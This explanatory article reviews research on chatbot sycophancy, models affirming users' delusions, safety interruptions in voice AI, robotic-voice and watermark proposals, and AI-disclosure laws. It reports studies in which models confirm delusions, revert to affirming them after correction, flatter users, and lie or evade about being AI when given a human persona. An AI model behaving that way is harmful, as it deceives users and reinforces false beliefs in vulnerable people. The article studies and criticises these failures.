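A model that agrees less isn't necessarily a better adviser. If half of all plans are good, and a chatbot endorses 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, a plan it endorses has only a 51% chance of being good. If an instruction to agree less cuts those rates to 50% and 45%, the chatbot endorses half as many bad plans, but the chance that an endorsed plan is good rises only to 53%. A good test therefore has to include true claims and sound plans, to check that the model still endorses them. Users also tend to rate less agreeable chatbots lower, which gives developers a reason to leave the instruction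 out.

### Training a model to hold its ground

Training can change behaviour more deeply than a prompt can, but the improvement may not extend to the cases that matter. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes retraining Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, with a scoring rule designed to reward honest answers when there is no answer key. In debates, the retrained model gave way at turn 4.9 on average, up from 1.5. On questions containing a false assumption, the average rose only from 2.8 to 3.0, which could be chance.

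This training might do little for the driver with the food-truck loan, because "He's signed a note, so I can't lose it" contains a false assumption. The debate score also has a weakness, because a model that never changes its position gets top marks even when the user has the better argument.

Training a model to sound cold can avoid the errors that warmth training causes, but it removes the warmth many people value. A better target is the style Shi and colleagues tested, which was warm about feelings and direct about facts.

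### Comforting someone without confirming a delusion

Being warm without agreeing is hardest when a user is both frightened and deluded. Psychiatric guidance recommends "non-collusive empathy", which means acknowledging the person's distress without accepting the belief behind it.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can do this. They had a language model play 30 invented people, based on 40 reported cases, in 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each. Each person had two versions, one distressed and deluded, the other only distressed. Another model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with human raters' scores.

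With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53–61%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of people's emotions than GPT-5.5 (0.71 versus 0.38 on a 0–2 scale), but this gap is uncertain because human raters often disagreed about dismissiveness. Still, GPT-5.5's results suggest that a model can avoid agreeing without becoming especially cold.

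The team then tried to improve the four weaker models. A standing safety prompt made them suggest outside help more often, but it didn't significantly reduce confirmation of delusions. Having the models assess the user's distress before replying didn't reduce confirmation either. It fell only when the models first judged whether the user was deluded, then wrote themselves guidance on how to respond, and then replied.

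The study's estimates are odds ratios, which convert only roughly to percentages here because they compare each method's effect in delusional conversations with its effect in the matched ones. If a model confirmed delusions in 55% of its replies, the successful method would reduce that to about 33%. The standing prompt would reduce it to about 42%, but that drop could be due to chance.

The method depends on recognising delusions, and some models were bad at that. Llama-3.1-8B flagged as delusional 62% of messages from people who were only distressed, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages. The extra steps also take time, which would delay the answer on a voice call unless the voice model started talking before they were finished.

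Corrections can wear off as well. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, told Claude Haiku 5.5 and other models to be honest partway through chats with simulated deluded users. The models challenged the delusion, then returned to affirming it within a few turns. They criticised the same claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreement causes it to revert, but hasn't tested this. Most of the experiments used one model and small samples.

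One way to reduce the effect is to monitor the whole conversation. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, simulated 34-turn chats in which a program scored how delusional the user's language was and the chatbot adjusted its replies to the score. This substantially slowed the growth of delusional language. However, the same score both guided the replies and measured the result, and the simulated users were a language model imitating Reddit posts.

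The choice of model may matter more than any of these additions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) found that every model it tested tended to perpetuate delusions. In a later study described by PC Gamer, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly with a simulated deluded user, while GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 did well. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and the much safer GPT-5.2 Instant, so a developer can evidently improve a great deal between models.

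### Interrupting the chatbot in mid-sentence

A company can hold back a written reply until a safety check finishes, but a spoken reply reaches the user as the model produces it. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live therefore checks the user's speech and the model's output throughout a call. If it detects potentially unsafe content, the system can redirect the reply, cut it off, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help on the screen. In higher-risk cases it can end the call. The user may still hear the start of a harmful sentence before the system intervenes.

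OpenAI's system card doesn't report how often these checks catch dangerous speech or interrupt harmless speech. Even a good detector could interrupt more harmless calls than dangerous ones. Suppose one call in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector interrupts 95% of those but also one harmless call in 1,000. In a million calls, it would interrupt 95 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Some of those 1,000 callers might be upset and badly want to keep talking.

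The checks also target dangers such as self-harm, so they would probably not intervene if GPT-Live cheerfully told the driver that the note secured the money.

### Making AI voices sound robotic

In Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that every talking AI should use a ring modulator. This is the effect that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices. It multiplies the sound of the voice by a steady low tone. A part of the voice at frequency *F* and a tone at frequency *f* then produce two new frequencies, *F* − *f* and *F* + *f*, because

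cos *A* cos *B* = ½[cos(*A* − *B*) + cos(*A* + *B*)].

A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has components at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on, a regular series that the ear hears as one note. Multiplying the voice by a 30 Hz tone produces new components at 170 and 230 Hz, 370 and 430 Hz, and so on. These don't fit the series, so the voice sounds rough and metallic. Mixing the result with the original voice keeps the words recognisable.

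Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 Hz and an effect strength of at least 20%. They say the effect needs little computing power, works in real time and in any language, and keeps speech intelligible. A listener should recognise it within a second, without waiting for a spoken announcement.

Commenters on Schneier on Security who tried the samples were less impressed, and several said the voice sounded like a bad phone line. One called such voices grating, another found them painful on headphones, and a third, who had some hearing loss, could barely follow the strongest sample. These few commenters were self-selected, but a remedy that makes speech harder to understand would be a serious problem for people who rely on voice because they can't read a screen.

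Schneier and Raghavan accept that scammers won't comply, but argue that most AI voices come from large companies that could. Widespread compliance could also help scammers, however. For example, out of 100 calls from unfamiliar voices, 50 might be from people, 40 from companies' AI agents and 10 from scammers' AI. If all of them sound human, the chance that a given voice belongs to a person is 50%. If the companies make their AI voices recognizable, 60 callers still sound human, and 50 of those are people. The chance that a human-sounding voice belongs to a person rises to 83%, which makes each scammer more believable.

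Nobody seems to have tested whether a ring modulator improves listeners' judgement, and Schneier and Raghavan report no experiment. A related paper, *What's the Difference?* (2026), compares a human-like voice with a machine-like one in AI-assisted self-diagnosis, focusing on confirmation bias. It cites a survey of earlier research in which people generally preferred human-like voices and often trusted them more, but the evidence on persuasion was inconsistent.

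Making a chatbot's voice robotic would probably help little. Gaiser and Utz found that people rated false answers as more credible when Alexa read them aloud, even though Alexa's voice was plainly synthetic. Spoken words would also still disappear as soon as they are said. A robotic voice might even make matters worse, because people struggling to follow a voice have less attention left for checking what it says.

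One reader proposed making AI voices duller instead of distorting them. Schroeder and Epley's experiment supports this. Speech seemed more human than text, but flattening its intonation and pace removed the difference. A duller voice should be easier to listen to than a distorted one, although flat speech loses the stress that helps listeners pick out important words.

### Will a chatbot admit to being a machine?

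Gausen and colleagues propose the less intrusive rule that an AI should always say what it is when someone asks directly. A role-playing chatbot could then claim to be a starship captain but not a human being. They asked six text models questions such as "Are you a human?" in 20 wordings. They tried each wording ten times with each of 35 sets of instructions, giving 7,000 replies per model. They also put the questions to two of the models in six synthetic voices. An evasive reply counted as a failure.

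| Instructions to the model | How often text models disclosed that they were AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always for most models, but much less often for Hume's EVI |
| Play a named person | Under 50% for most models |
| Play a named person and never break character | Lower still |
| Play a named person and never say you are AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

Giving a model a human name was often enough to make it evade or lie when asked whether it was an AI. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the instructions still left disclosure below 25% when other instructions forbade it. The researchers therefore want developers to build the rule into the model through training or filters, so that a company using the model can't switch it off by adding an instruction.

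Speech had no consistent effect. GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text, while the results for EVI were mixed. The test covered single questions in English and predates GPT-Live, so it doesn't measure how a newer model would answer ten minutes into a friendly call.

This remedy helps only people who think to ask. Someone who believes their daughter is on the phone begging for money is unlikely to ask whether the caller is a language model.

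### Does knowing it is a machine help?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI matters for phone calls and scams, but ChatGPT users generally already know that it is a program. Experiments by Cohn and colleagues on voice and by Cheng and colleagues on agreement suggest that this knowledge doesn't remove either effect.

A warning that chatbots flatter people is more relevant, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that even partial suspicion helps. In a simulation described by The Decoder, perfectly rational users who knew about the flattery were safer than those who didn't, but they could still spiral into false beliefs. Users who know that a chatbot flatters people still can't tell whether a particular compliment is deserved.

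Learning the right answer probably works better, since it made a consistently wrong AI much less persuasive in Jones and colleagues' experiment. A chatbot could therefore suggest a quick outside check, such as asking the driver's bank what a signed note is worth. It would have to do so before the driver lends the money, because feedback from the truck's failure would come very late.

### A watermark that listeners can't hear

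OpenAI says that since July 31, 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried Google's SynthID watermark, a pattern in the sound that software can detect but people can't hear. OpenAI offers a public tool for checking recordings and lets other organisations build the check into their own systems. A journalist who receives a suspicious clip could use the tool to find out whether it came from OpenAI.

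The watermark gives no warning during a call. The listener has to become suspicious, record the call and know that the tool exists. Automatic checking of live audio would be more useful, but Gausen and colleagues call this an open problem because the check has to be fast and cheap. A clip without the watermark could still come from another company's AI, or could have lost the mark through compression or editing.

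People don't reliably notice synthetic speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current software can imitate. Erscoi and Kinnunen note that listeners still expect synthetic voices to have a robotic rhythm, which newer systems don't always have.

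### What the law requires

Lawmakers have focused on disclosure. Gausen and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act and California's BOT Act require AI systems to identify themselves as AI, but offer little guidance on how to do this in a live conversation.

The EU Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require disclosure where it is obvious from the context that a person is dealing with an AI. A restaurant's phone agent would normally have to identify itself as an AI, whereas someone who has just opened ChatGPT would normally know already. The Act also requires companies to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form, and an inaudible watermark can satisfy this requirement. It set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties.

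California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The law exempts customer-service bots and smart speakers that don't form a continuing relationship with the user.

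China's rules on human-like AI services, first published in draft in December 2025, deal more directly with emotional design. The draft barred companies from designing services to addict users or replace human contact, and required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

A chatbot could follow all these disclosure rules and still mislead the driver. It could disclose that it is an AI, watermark its output and suggest a break, but still say that the signed note makes the loan safe.
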